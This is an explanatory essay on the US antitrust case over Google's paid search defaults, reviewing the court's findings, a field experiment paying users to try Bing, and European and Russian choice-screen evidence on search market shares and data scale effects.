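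Neither count measures how many queries rivals lost, because many people whose searches went through a covered access point would have used Google anyway. In the invented browser example, the default contract covered a billion queries, but the rival would have received only 100 million more of them if users had chosen for themselves. The 50% foreclosure figure is the share of the market that rivals could not compete for on equal terms, and their actual loss was presumably much smaller.

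The court's case for serious harm therefore depended on how much even a modest number of extra users would have helped rivals. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one of its ranking signals on thirteen months of user data, which Microsoft would need more than seventeen years to collect. That comparison mostly restates the market shares, since Google's share of about 90% is fifteen times Bing's 6%. It doesn't measure how much the extra data improve a search engine. The court relied on experts and engineers to judge that, and researchers have since studied it.

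The court used Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, as an example of a new competitor. Neeva raised enough money to build its own index, developed a ranking system that used AI, and could answer 60% of queries without help from another engine, but it shut down within four years of launching. The court found that it failed in part because it had to rely on less efficient ways of reaching users. Neeva also charged a subscription for something that Google gives away.

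Venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone" because even an excellent search engine could not make money without a way to reach users. The court found that Microsoft also had little reason to invest more because it had almost no chance of winning a default.

The contracts also affected Apple, which had no search engine but had developed the capacity to launch one. The court found that Google's payments "unquestionably" helped to keep Apple from doing so. This supports the suspicion in economic theory that a dominant company may be paying a potential competitor to stay out of the market. But the finding is about Apple's incentives, and Apple might have decided against running a search engine for other reasons.

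Google argues that competition always takes customers from the companies that lose, so rivals' small scale cannot in itself be a violation. The court agreed with that principle but held Google liable because its long contracts kept rivals away from the most efficient access points, which was bound to keep them small, and Google used the resulting profits to pay for the next contracts. An appeals court generally overturns a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong, and according to the government, Google does not claim that these are.

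### Whether Google won on merit

Google's main defence is that Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine. Much of the record supports this. The court found that Google had long been the best, particularly on phones. Apple's internal study in 2021 rated Google above Bing on every search access point, and an Apple executive testified that the company had to pick what was best for its customers. Google also cites Mozilla's return to it from Yahoo.

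Google's share of searches on Windows computers is about 80%, even though Windows comes with Microsoft's Edge browser and Bing as the defaults. This is good evidence that many people will make an effort to avoid Bing, but it is less clear that they do so to use Google Search. Google attributes its share largely to people downloading Chrome because they like the browser, and Chrome's default search engine is Google.

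Microsoft offered Apple all of the advertising revenue that Bing would earn as Safari's default search engine, but Apple still expected to make less than it did from Google. Bing earned less per query, and Apple thought many users would leave it for Google. The court concluded that no price Microsoft could offer would make the switch profitable for Apple. In the invented example, the weaker search engine could match the winning offer by giving up 75% of its income, whereas Microsoft's actual offer of 100% was too low.

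Google says it won this contest fairly. The court found no genuine competition for the contract, because the rival offer could never have succeeded. Which view is right depends largely on why Bing was so weak. Google deserved to win if Microsoft simply invested too late and built a worse product. But if Bing earned little because earlier contracts had denied it users, data and advertisers, Google won each contract partly because it had won the one before. Apple's comparison cannot show which explanation is correct, because Apple made it in 2021, when Google had already been the exclusive default in Safari for sixteen years.

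The government argues that even a company with the best product and the best price may not use contract terms to stop rivals from competing effectively, so its case does not depend on Bing being good. Google therefore had to justify the exclusive terms themselves. It argued that they made browsers work out of the box, increased the number of searches, paid for better browsers and kept devices secure. The court found that Google had not shown why any of these benefits required exclusivity. For example, a browser works just as well out of the box if its maker can change the default the next year.

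The two sides also disagree about the legal test. The judge asked whether the contracts "reasonably appear capable" of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly. Google argues that this phrase, from the Microsoft ruling, applies only to causation, and that a court must first find that a company did something other than compete on the merits. Google says the judge's approach would make success itself illegal, because a monopolist that offers the best product at the best price will tend to keep its monopoly. The government answers that the judge drew this distinction and found that Google had relied on means other than competition on the merits. If the appeals court agrees with Google about the test, it could overturn the liability ruling even if the facts stay the same.

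Under either reading, the judge did not have to work out what Google's market share would have been without the contracts. Google complains that the court never found how much of its position came from the contracts. The government points to five pages of findings on causation in the later remedies opinion, where the court concluded that the contracts kept widening Google's lead in data.

Google had about 80% of US queries in 2009 and 89.2% in 2020. Google says the earlier figure shows it was dominant well before the conduct at issue, although it had been paying for the Safari default since 2005. The rise after 2009 coincided with the move to phones. Google prepared early for that move and Microsoft was slow to anticipate it, but Google's contracts also covered both Safari and Android on phones. A better product and better-protected defaults would each have increased Google's share.

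## Field experiments on which search engine people choose

The trial record lacks direct evidence of what Google's users do with a different default. Researchers can get that evidence from an experiment that changes the default for people picked at random. Allcott and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment with US desktop users to separate a real preference for Google from three other reasons for staying with it: the trouble of changing a setting, never thinking about switching, and believing Bing is worse than it is.

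### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited adults in March and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants had to use Google or Bing, with Chrome or Microsoft's Edge as the only browser on a computer they did not often share. To check their default search engine, each participant typed "potato" into the address bar and reported which search engine showed the results.

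Then 2,354 people installed a browser extension that logged when they searched, which search engine they used and whether they clicked on a result, but not the words they typed. The final analysis covers the 1,461 people who searched often enough, used one search engine consistently and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google, nearly all on Chrome.

The researchers assigned the Google users at random to these groups:

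| Group | People | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Instructions for changing bookmarks |
| Active Choice | 149 | A question about which default they wanted, with help to set it |
| Default Change | 136 | An offer of $10 to use Bing for 2 days, then no further instructions |
| Switch Bonus, $1 | 74 | An offer of $1 to use Bing for 14 days, then the Active Choice question |
| Switch Bonus, $10 | 895 | The same, for $10 |
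| Switch Bonus, $25 | 90 | The same, for $25 |

To earn the money, people had to make Bing their default and do at least 90% of their searches on it. Of the 65 Bing users in the final sample, 32 got the Active Choice question and 33 were offered $10 to use Google for two weeks.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2024) set out the groups and main comparisons in *Pre-Analysis Plan* before they collected any data, which left them less room to pick favourable results afterwards. They hoped for a final sample of about 2,000.

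### What people chose

Asking Google users to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Only 1.2% of the 149 people in the Active Choice group, or about two people, switched to Bing, and Bing's share of the group's searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%. With so few people, the true switching rate could plausibly be 4%, but that would still be small. Among Bing users asked the same question, 14% switched to Google. That is only four or five people, but it suggests that choice screens on every computer, including those where Bing is the default, could increase Google's total share.

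Many more people switched to Bing when they were paid to. During the two paid weeks, Bing's share of searches was 31% in the $1 group, 64% in the $10 group and 74% in the $25 group. Many Google users therefore prefer it only weakly, though some would not give it up for $25.

When the payments ended, the Switch Bonus group chose a default in a second survey and got help setting it. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% kept Bing. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the whole Switch Bonus group, including people who had turned down the money, and 2.5% in the Active Choice group. Both groups had chosen freely with the same help, but many people in the Switch Bonus group had first used Bing for two weeks.

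The Default Change group had to use Bing for only two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. Of this group, 81% accepted the offer. Among those who then switched, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers later asked some of those still using Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they wanted to keep it and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

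Paying people for two days therefore left more of them on Bing than paying them for two weeks. After a month, Bing had about 40% of searches in the whole Default Change group, compared with 22% in the Switch Bonus group. This is partly because more people accepted the shorter offer. Inertia probably explains much of the rest of the difference, since only the Switch Bonus group had to choose again.

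News coverage often gives slightly different figures. For example, Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Google Dominates the Search Engine Market* reports that 1.1% of Google users switched when asked, a figure from a January 2025 version of Allcott and colleagues' paper.

### Worse results and fewer ads

The extension altered Bing for some people in the $10 group without notifying them. One change reversed the order of the organic results on each page, so the best link came last. Another removed most of the ads. Some people got both changes and some got neither.

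People noticed the reversed results. The share of searches that led to a click on the top link fell by 15 percentage points, and people's opinion of Bing improved much less than among those who saw the normal version. Yet after the second survey, Bing's share was only 3.4 points lower among people who had seen reversed results, though the true effect could be anything from zero to a loss of 9 points.

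Removing the ads did not make Bing more popular either, nor did it clearly change how people felt about the number of ads on Bing. A fault in the extension may have affected some people who went past the first page of results, but excluding these people did not change the conclusion. The experiment therefore gives little support to the assumption in economic models that users leave a search engine when it shows them more ads, although it tested fewer ads on Bing rather than more ads on Google.

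### Search as an experience good

Allcott and colleagues conclude that search is an experience good. Their main evidence is the difference between the Switch Bonus and Active Choice groups. If Google users had already known what Bing was like, using it for two weeks should not have changed what they chose.

Google users who accepted the $10 also came to rate Bing more highly. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better), their average rating was −1.43 before they used Bing and had risen by 0.53 after two weeks, about a third of the way to rating the two search engines equally. They had expected Bing's links to be almost as unhelpful as the reversed results turned out to be. Of those who chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

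Bing users learned little from trying Google. Google's share was 16% among those who had been paid to use it for two weeks, about the same as the 18% among those who had only chosen a search engine. They probably knew Google already, so lack of experience works against Bing but not Google.

However, experience can change people's choices without correcting a mistake. Of the people who kept Bing, 57% said they had got used to it, which doesn't necessarily mean they had learned it was good. Allcott and colleagues reran their calculations assuming that people were forming habits instead of learning. The predicted market shares hardly changed, but the case for exposing people to Bing is weaker if they only get used to whatever they have.

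Microsoft also pays people to use Bing through a rewards programme worth up to $10 a month. Two thirds of the Bing users in the study cited rewards as a reason for using it. People who take surveys for money may care about rewards more than most. Google users with the $10 offer and an unaltered Bing also searched more during the paid weeks, 16.2 times a day instead of 12.7. Allcott and colleagues suggest that these users may have needed more attempts to find things, but the users could also have been collecting points. If rewards were part of what people discovered about Bing, the results apply less to a search engine that offers none.

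Earlier experiments by Vásquez Duque, in *The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, also found that people underestimate Bing. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, searched for the answers to trivia questions and earned a bonus for getting them right. Half had to choose a search engine. The other half started with a randomly assigned one but could switch.

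He measured the effect of a default by comparing how often people used a search engine when it was the default with how often they picked it when they had to choose. In an article for ProMarket, he puts this effect at close to 50% for every search engine except Google, and at about 30% for weather apps. Google gained nothing from being the default because most people chose it anyway.

Many people who started with Bing or Yahoo tried that search engine before switching to Google. Bing's reputation improved with use but Yahoo's did not, although both used the same search technology. If people had judged only the results, both reputations should have improved about equally. A default may therefore do little for a brand that people have already dismissed.

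Vásquez Duque expects defaults to matter less in real life than in a game of up to five questions, because more people would take the trouble to switch. Results from the Default Change group give some reason to doubt this, because those who had switched still made 46% of their searches on Bing after two months. The two studies agree about choice screens. Vásquez Duque's *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (2025) finds that they typically move market shares by less than 2%.

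### A model of why people stay

To predict the effects of policies they could not test, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which people choose between Google and Bing. Everyone knows how good their browser's default search engine is but may be wrong about the other one until they have used it. Some people never reconsider the default. The rest reconsider it from time to time, and switch if they expect to gain more than the switching cost. The share of a browser's users who end up with the search engine that is not its default is

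(1 − φ) × S(Δ − c)

where φ is the share of people who never reconsider and Δ is how much better people think the other search engine is, which is negative if they think it is worse. The switching cost, c, is spread over the time that people expect to benefit from the change. S(x) is the share of people whose personal taste for the default is weaker than x.

Each part of the experiment helps measure one of these quantities. The Active Choice group shows what people think of Bing before using it, and the three payments show how strongly they feel. The Switch Bonus group's second choice shows what they learned. The Default Change group drifted back to Google, and the speed of that drift and the point at which it stopped show how many people reconsider and how often.

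The researchers estimate that 34% of people never reconsider, with a margin of error from 20% to 41%. The others have an 82% chance of reconsidering in any two weeks. The researchers put the switching cost at less than one cent per two weeks. That estimate depends mainly on the small difference between the Control and Active Choice groups, where hardly anyone wanted Bing, so it is weak evidence about people who want to leave Google.

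The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. This 21-cent drop raises the share of Chrome users who would choose Bing from about 3% to 18%, because many people are close to indifferent between the two.

The formula shows why the default still matters when people are well informed. If 18% of Chrome users would prefer Bing and Google is the default, only the 66% who ever reconsider can act on that preference, so about 12% of all Chrome users switch to Bing. If Bing is the default instead, it keeps those 12% and the 34% who never reconsider, for a total of 46%.

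### What the model predicts for policies

The researchers adjusted the mix of Chrome and Edge users to match the US desktop market and simulated several changes. The figures below show consumer surplus, the value people get from a service beyond what they pay for it, in dollars per user per year compared with 2024. The shares count only Google and Bing.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in points | Change in consumer surplus |
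|---|---|---|---|
| Situation in 2024 | 88.9% | – | – |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | −13.1 | +$5.92 |
| Correct beliefs only | 79.7% | −9.2 | +$0.32 |
| Everyone chooses, in Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +0.2 | +$5.47 |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | −1.3 | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −38.8 | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | −14.8 | +$0.06 |
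| Bing pays its users $10 every two weeks | 51.7% | −37.2 | +$107.36 |

Without any of the three frictions, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have three quarters of the market, so most of its desktop lead over Bing reflects what informed people prefer. But the model keeps the quality of both search engines fixed at 2024 levels, so it cannot show how good Bing would have become if it had been the default more often in earlier years.

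Almost all of the $5.92 gain would go to Edge users who have Bing but would prefer Google. They would gain an average of $42 a year, while Chrome users would gain 61 cents. In this model, Microsoft's default does more direct harm to the people who use it than Google's does. But the estimate for Edge comes from fewer than 70 people.

A choice screen in Chrome would change little because people would choose before they had tried Bing.

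Making Bing the default everywhere would move the most users to Bing, but cause a large loss for those who prefer Google and never change back. The size of that loss is uncertain because the researchers offered nobody more than $25 and treat any stronger preference as if it were worth $25. If they raise this limit to $50, the estimated loss grows from $73 to $110 a year.

Allcott and colleagues also assume in their model that people who strongly prefer Google are as likely to be inattentive as everyone else. If the people who care most notice an unwanted default soonest, the loss would be smaller. They considered a version in which people pay attention when it is worth the effort, but rejected it because too many people in the Default Change group stayed with Bing. However, everyone in that group had agreed to use Bing, and the 19% who refused may include those who would have switched back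 soonest.

People who search a lot also seem less likely to be inattentive. An estimated 17% of heavy searchers are inattentive, though this figure is imprecise, compared with 38% of light searchers. When the researchers weighted people by how much they search, making Bing the default lowered Google's share by 26 percentage points instead of 39.

Allcott and colleagues use the Bing default to approximate a payment ban, assuming that Bing would outbid other search engines for the defaults. But a payment ban would not stop Google from making its own search engine the default in Chrome. Nearly all the movement in the Bing default scenario comes from Chrome users, so the approximation probably overstates what a payment ban alone would do on desktop computers.

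The delayed choice screen combines the two approaches. Everyone would start with Bing, and after two weeks Chrome users would have to choose. Google would lose 15 points, and consumer surplus would hardly change. The researchers assume people would go through the two weeks once every six years, when they replace a computer. On that assumption, the two weeks cost Chrome users 54 cents a year, slightly less than the 61 cents they gain from knowing both search engines. If people replaced their computers every three years, the cost would double and they would lose about 47 cents a year overall.

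In an article for ProMarket, the researchers recommend a version of this policy that would ban a monopolist from buying default positions and require a choice screen once people had had time to try an alternative. Paying users directly would also expose them to Bing, but most of the $107 gain in the table is the money they receive. According to Slashdot, Colorado's attorney general said the research helped inspire the states' request that Google fund "short-term incentive payments" as part of a campaign about other search engines.

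### How far the results extend

Several of the researchers have ties to Microsoft or Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. Microsoft supplied Bing's search records for a separate part of the study, on the value of data, but had no right to review the paper. The findings do not clearly favour either company, since most people prefer Google even after trying Bing, but Google also benefits from people never trying Bing.

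The participants were younger and more educated than US adults overall. Their average age was 36, compared with 48, and 58% had a college degree, compared with 33%. Adjusting for age, income and education raises the estimated effect of the delayed choice screen, with Google losing 19 points instead of 15. But everyone in the study takes surveys for money, which the adjustment cannot correct for. Such people may be easier to persuade with a dollar, so the general public might need larger payments to try Bing.

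The model also leaves out advertisers and the companies' responses. A larger Bing might give advertisers a better deal and give Microsoft more reason to invest, which would add to the benefits. The case for a delayed choice screen depends on such effects, since users themselves would gain only 6 cents a year. Google might respond by improving its results or showing fewer ads, and so lose fewer users than the model predicts.

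People in the experiment could choose only between Google and Bing, so it provides no direct evidence about DuckDuckGo, Brave or chatbots. It ended in June 2024, when AI answers were only beginning to appear in Google's results. Bing already had an AI chat feature, and people's opinion of that feature improved by 0.64 points after they used it, more than their opinion of the links did. Google has since added AI Overviews and AI Mode, so someone who tried Bing for two weeks now might reach a different conclusion.

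The largest gap in the evidence concerns phones. Parts of the experiment could not run on them, so everyone in it used Chrome or Edge on a computer. The court case was mostly about Safari and Android. Changing the default may also be harder on a phone, because phones have several places to start a search.

DuckDuckGo's *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* gives a much larger estimate for phones. The company showed a menu of search engines to 9,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and predicted that such a menu would cut Google's mobile share by 20%, 22% and 16% respectively. DuckDuckGo had an interest in the result, because it had already met US Justice Department officials to discuss requiring such a menu on Android, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). Menu choices in a test are also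 weaker evidence than two months of recorded searches.

*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that could fill part of this gap. It has fifteen groups, nine of them on iPhones, and uses Apple's Shortcuts app to change Safari's default search engine automatically. Some iPhone users choose from a list of five search engines, some get the same list with Google last or missing, and some get DuckDuckGo as their default without a choice. The researchers will check again later whether people have kept the change and whether their opinion of each search engine has shifted. The paper does not yet report results.

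## What happened when defaults changed or users were asked to choose

Allcott and colleagues could not run their full experiment on phones. An experiment on individual users also cannot show how phone makers and rival search engines respond when the rules change for everyone. Evidence on phone users and on these companies' responses comes from natural experiments, in which a company or regulator changes the default and researchers compare the results with those in places where the rules stayed the same.

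### Android in Russia, Turkey and Europe

In 2017 and 2018, regulators in Russia, Turkey and the EU took action against Google's Android contracts. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that Google's share of mobile search then fell by more than 10 percentage points in Russia and Turkey, but by less than 1 point in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

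Decarolis, Li and Paternollo applied a method called difference-in-differences to monthly figures from Statcounter. It takes the change in Google's share in a place with new rules and subtracts the change in places without them, to remove trends that affected both. The table does this with simple averages from the 2023 working version of their paper, covering the 18 months before and after each change. The comparison group is European countries outside the EEA.

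| | Google's share before | Google's share after | Change | Change in comparison countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | 98.50% | 98.19% | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Russia | 67.07% | 57.99% | −9.08 | +0.69 | −9.77 |
| Turkey | 96.82% | 86.54% | −10.28 | +0.41 | −10.69 |

The estimates depend on which countries and years the researchers include. In the 2023 version, Google's loss in Russia ranges from 7.6 to 12.2 points.

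Russia's regulator acted on a complaint from Yandex, the country's largest search engine. Under a settlement in April 2017, Google had to let phone makers preinstall rival search engines and ask users to choose between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. The settlement covered Android phones already in use as well as new ones, and ran for six years and nine months, according to AFP's *Google reaches $7.8 mn antitrust settlement with Russia* (2017). In *Celebration of Choice*, Yandex's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said 55 million people would get the choice.

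Many of them already used Yandex on a computer. Fortune (2017) reported that Yandex had about half of the Russian search market overall in August 2017, but only 32.6% on phones. By July 2019, Yandex and Google had almost equal shares on phones.

Across the countries with new rules, Decarolis and colleagues found that a rival whose desktop market share had been 10 percentage points higher beforehand gained about 4 percentage points more on phones. This fits the conclusion of Allcott and colleagues that search is an experience good, meaning that people have to use a search engine to judge it. Russians who used Yandex at home already had an idea of what it would be like on a phone. Bing was an exception to the pattern, perhaps because it owes much of its desktop share to being the default on Windows.

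Vasquez Duque objects to using Russia as evidence that choice screens work, because Google also had to end its exclusive contracts there. Russians may also have favoured Yandex because it is Russian. Decarolis and colleagues checked whether anti-American feeling rose at the same time and found no sign of it. That does not fully answer the objection, because even a constant preference for a Russian company would start to affect market shares once phones offered a choice.

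Turkey had no choice screen, but its regulator barred Google from requiring phone makers to make it the default or paying them to do so. The 2023 estimate of Google's 11-point loss uses data only up to February 2020. Vasquez Duque attributes the shift partly to a deal that made Yandex the default on Huawei phones in Turkey, but Yandex announced that deal in May 2020, so it can explain little of the estimated loss.

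The timing in Turkey is also a problem for the study, because Google's share began to fall soon after the regulator's decision in September 2018, almost a year before Google first changed its contracts. Yandex was expanding its other services in Turkey and courting phone makers, which might have won it users even under the old rules.

The EU also made Google loosen its contracts. From October 2018, phone makers there could license Google's app store without taking Chrome or Google Search. They had to pay for the licence, but Google offered them money to preinstall both apps. In an online appendix, Decarolis and colleagues report no visible change in market shares and suspect that Google's payments are the reason. The contrast with Turkey supports the argument that payments matter more than licence wording, but the two cases also differed in other ways.

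### Europe's choice screens before 2024

Google introduced its first European choice screen for Android in April 2019. It appeared when people opened the app store and offered them extra search apps and browsers to download. In March 2020 Google replaced it with a screen that let people choose their default search engine when they set up a new Android phone or tablet in the EEA or Britain. The new screen listed Google and three other search engines in random order, and the user's choice became the default in Chrome and the home screen search box.

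Google auctioned the other three places every three months, separately for each country. Each search engine bid the amount it would pay Google for every user who selected it. The three highest bidders appeared on the screen and paid the fourth-highest bid for each user who selected them.

*Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2023) shows that whether search engines pay for each user gained or for each appearance on the choice screen has a large effect on who wins. Google charged for each user gained. Suppose search engine A earns $12 from each user but only 1 person in 100 would choose it, while B earns $5 from each user and 10 in 100 would choose it. A can bid up to $12 per user and B only $5, so A wins. If Google had charged for appearances, 100 appearances would have been worth $12 to A and $50 to B, so B would have won. Google's auction therefore favoured search engines that earned a lot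 from a few users, and it gave all of them a reason to show more ads or collect more data, even if that made them less popular.

DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and three other search engines complained publicly about the auction in October 2020. Places have been free since September 2021. The screen can list twelve search engines, with the country's five most popular at the top in random order.

Decarolis and colleagues found no significant effect from this change, although Google's largest rival in each country now always appeared. This result counts against a prediction in the 2023 version of their paper. They had noticed that Google lost more in countries where its largest rival won more auctions, and calculated that Google would lose about 3 points if that rival always appeared.

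A simpler explanation for the small European effect is that few people saw the screen. iPhone users and Android users who kept their old phones did not see it. Decarolis and colleagues use phone sales data to estimate that about 95 in 100 people who saw the screen chose Google, compared with the 98 in 100 who used it before. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly people replace their phones. Even so, a loss of 3 percentage points is far smaller than the fall of about 20% that DuckDuckGo predicted from its test menus. The effect varied between countries, from about half a percentage point in Britain and Italy to just over 2 points in Germany and Austria.

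The choice of comparison countries can distort such small effects. In the 2023 version, Yandex appears to gain 1.2 percentage points from the choice screen in the EEA, but its average share there afterwards was only 0.2%. Most of the apparent gain must come from Yandex losing share in the comparison countries. The same comparison produced the largest estimate of Google's loss, 1.4 points.

### Choice screens under the Digital Markets Act

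The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology companies, has required Apple and Google to show choice screens since March 2024. But iPhone users choose a browser on Apple's screen, not a search engine, and someone who switches from Safari to Firefox still has Google as the default.

Vasquez Duque estimates that the law has reduced Google's share of search in the EU by 0.56 percentage points (margin of error 0.39 to 0.71) and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. He used trends in other rich countries to estimate what would have happened without the law. The effect on Chrome is close to the 2.1 points he estimates Internet Explorer lost after 2010, when the European Commission made Microsoft show Windows users a list of browsers.

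The estimate for Google is odd in two ways. The largest shift came in June 2024, not March, possibly because new phones take time to reach people. Ecosia was the only search engine with a clear gain, of less than 0.01 points, so it is unclear where Google's lost share went.

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger figures. It compares the number of people using Firefox each day in the 27 EU countries and 43 others. It estimates that, from fifteen months after the screens began, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones in the EU, and 12% more on Android, than it would have had without the law.

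These results are compatible with Vasquez Duque's because Firefox started from a small base. If it had 0.5% of a market, for example, an increase of 113% would bring it to about 1.1%. Vasquez Duque found that Firefox and Opera gained the most among browsers, but less than half a percentage point each.

The difference between iPhones and Android is probably due largely to how Apple and Google introduced the screens. Apple showed its screen to existing iPhone users the first time they opened Safari after an update. A later update removed the "Not Now" button and put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset phones, and Chrome usually kept its place on the home screen whatever the user chose. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a screen.

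Mozilla supplied the data, and two of the seven researchers work there, yet Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* calls them independent. It also reports that people who pick Firefox on a choice screen are five times as likely to keep using it. That is weak evidence about the screens, since people who pick a browser from a list may have wanted it already.

Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect in December 2025, also requires choice screens. The study by Akesson and colleagues cannot measure the effect of Japan's screens because its data end that month and it uses Japan as a comparison country.

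### Firefox's move to Yahoo, and Bing on Edge

In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox, a case that came up in the US trial, and it later went back to Google. Google told the appeals court that Mozilla returned because users wanted Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. If that is right, a browser maker that picks a worse search engine soon regrets it, and being the default does little to protect Google from competitors.

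The U.S. Department of Justice instead emphasises the court's finding that few people change a default. On this view, the important users are those who had been using Google but stayed with Yahoo. Both readings can be true, because a default can keep many users and still annoy enough of the others to be a bad deal for the browser.

The Firefox case is weaker evidence about Bing than it seems, because in Vásquez Duque's experiments Bing's reputation improved with use and Yahoo's did not. The case also has no comparison group, so some of the fall in searches could have come from people who left Firefox for reasons unrelated to Yahoo.

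Microsoft's Edge is the main browser where Bing is the default. The trial court found that Bing had about 80% of searches on Edge and Google about 20%, almost the reverse of their shares across all Windows computers. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) quotes an email from a Google employee who looked into this in 2016 and offered two explanations, "tyranny of the default" or a surprisingly strong loyalty to Bing.

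Google prefers to cite its 80% share on Windows, but the people who download Chrome also make Bing's share on Edge hard to interpret, because those who stay on Edge mostly like Bing or don't much care. In the small sample of Bing users that Allcott and colleagues studied, 14% switched to Google when asked. If the same proportion of Bing users on Edge switched, Bing's share on Edge would fall from 80% to about 69%.

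Two of Google's rivals argued that defaults strongly influence which search engine people use. DuckDuckGo's chief executive testified that its best way of gaining users had been to be the default, as it briefly was in the Brave browser in some countries. Microsoft's chief executive called the idea that users have a choice "bogus", according to trial slides from the US Department of Justice. Both companies stood to gain from a ruling against Google.

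### Comparison with the controlled experiments

The estimated effects of choice screens in Europe are similar in size to the 1.3 points that Allcott and colleagues predict Google would lose from a choice screen in Chrome, although the European estimates come from phones and from longer lists of search engines. The US government presented evidence at trial that few Europeans had switched, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults*. This supports the government's case that choice screens are too weak a remedy, but it also fits Google's claim that people prefer Google.

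The experiment and the Turkish case also both show that changing the default moves more people than asking them to choose. But only the experiment isolates the effect of the default. Phone makers in Turkey could choose which search engine to install, so the result there reflects their decisions as well as users'. The Turkish case is therefore a better guide to what a ban on exclusive contracts might do in practice, though it is less useful for judging how strongly a default keeps an individual user from switching.

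Russia and Turkey are also atypical. In both, the regulator acted after a complaint from Yandex, which had the money and the motive to take advantage of new rules. Where Google has no such rival, the same rules would probably achieve less. With only one country in each comparison, anything else that happened there at the same time also counts as an effect of the rules. For example, Ukraine banned Yandex in May 2017, and some Ukrainians may have kept using it through connections that made them appear to be in Russia. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that this accounts for at most about 1 point of Yandex's gain.

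Natural experiments can show longer-term effects. Allcott and colleagues followed people for two months, whereas the effects in Europe grew for as long as researchers measured them. The increase in Firefox use on iPhones grew from 12% in the first month of the Digital Markets Act to 113% after more than a year. Part of that growth came from Apple showing the choice screen again, so it does not mean that people kept changing their minds after choosing.

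## Whether more user data makes a better search engine

The studies of defaults and choice screens compare search engines as they are, so they cannot show whether Google is better partly because its defaults brought it more data. In its remedies opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called user data a "critical input" and Google's lead in data a cornerstone of its success. Google argues that the returns to data fall off quickly, so a rival with far fewer users can have most of the data it needs. If so, a company with a better algorithm could overtake Google, but if the court is right, that company might fail because it has too few users.

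The court accepted that additional user data brings diminishing returns. But it found that nobody had established where the decline begins, and that data still has some value beyond that point. Google pays to store very large amounts of old data, which suggests that it also considers that data valuable.

### How search engines use the data

Besides the link a user chose, click-and-query data include how long the user hovered over a link and how quickly they came back from a page, according to a passage of the court's opinion in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. A quick return suggests that the page didn't help.

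A search engine can use queries to decide which pages are worth crawling and how often to fetch them again. If most people who search for "dandylion" click on pages about dandelions, the engine can treat the two spellings as one. It can also rank results higher if earlier users found them useful and lower if they abandoned them. Clicks also show when a query's meaning has changed. Google's documents give the example of "us open", which refers to golf in June and tennis in September.

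For a popular query, a search engine soon has thousands of clicks and gains little from more. It can run short of clicks on rare queries, often called long-tail queries. According to a Google document, these make up about a third of the company's query volume and 90% of all distinct queries. Local searches are often rare because they concern one place, and searches about this morning's news have no click history.

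In one week, people searched for 3.7 million different phrases on Google, Bing or both. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The count measures Google's lead in data but not the benefit of that data, since an engine with many times more queries would receive more phrases whether or not they improved its results. Apple's 2021 study bears more directly on the benefit, since it found that Google's lead over Bing in relevance was particularly strong for rare queries.

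### Evidence from search logs

Simply comparing popular queries with rare ones exaggerates the value of data, because some popular queries are easy to answer anyway. A search engine could satisfy someone who types "facebook.com" even if nobody had typed it before.

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by following the same queries as they became more popular. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. They had browser logs of hundreds of billions of searches on two large search engines, and picked out queries that had been rare for three months but reached 1,000 to 2,000 clicks within the year. About 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other fit this description. The click-through rate, a measure of how often people click on a result, started at around 70% and rose by about 2 percentage points over the first thousand clicks. About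 98% of clicks went to pages the engine already had, so the rise came from better ranking of those pages rather than from new ones.

The same study found that rare queries are less isolated than they look. Both engines gave excellent results for what appeared to be the first ever search for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", because they already had data on similar queries. When He and colleagues grouped 1.1 billion queries by the pages people clicked on, they found about a tenth as many distinct intentions. A thousand searches for related queries predicted a rise in click-through of about 2 points, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 4.5. Data on related queries helps a small engine, but it helps a large one more, because the large one has more queries to link together.

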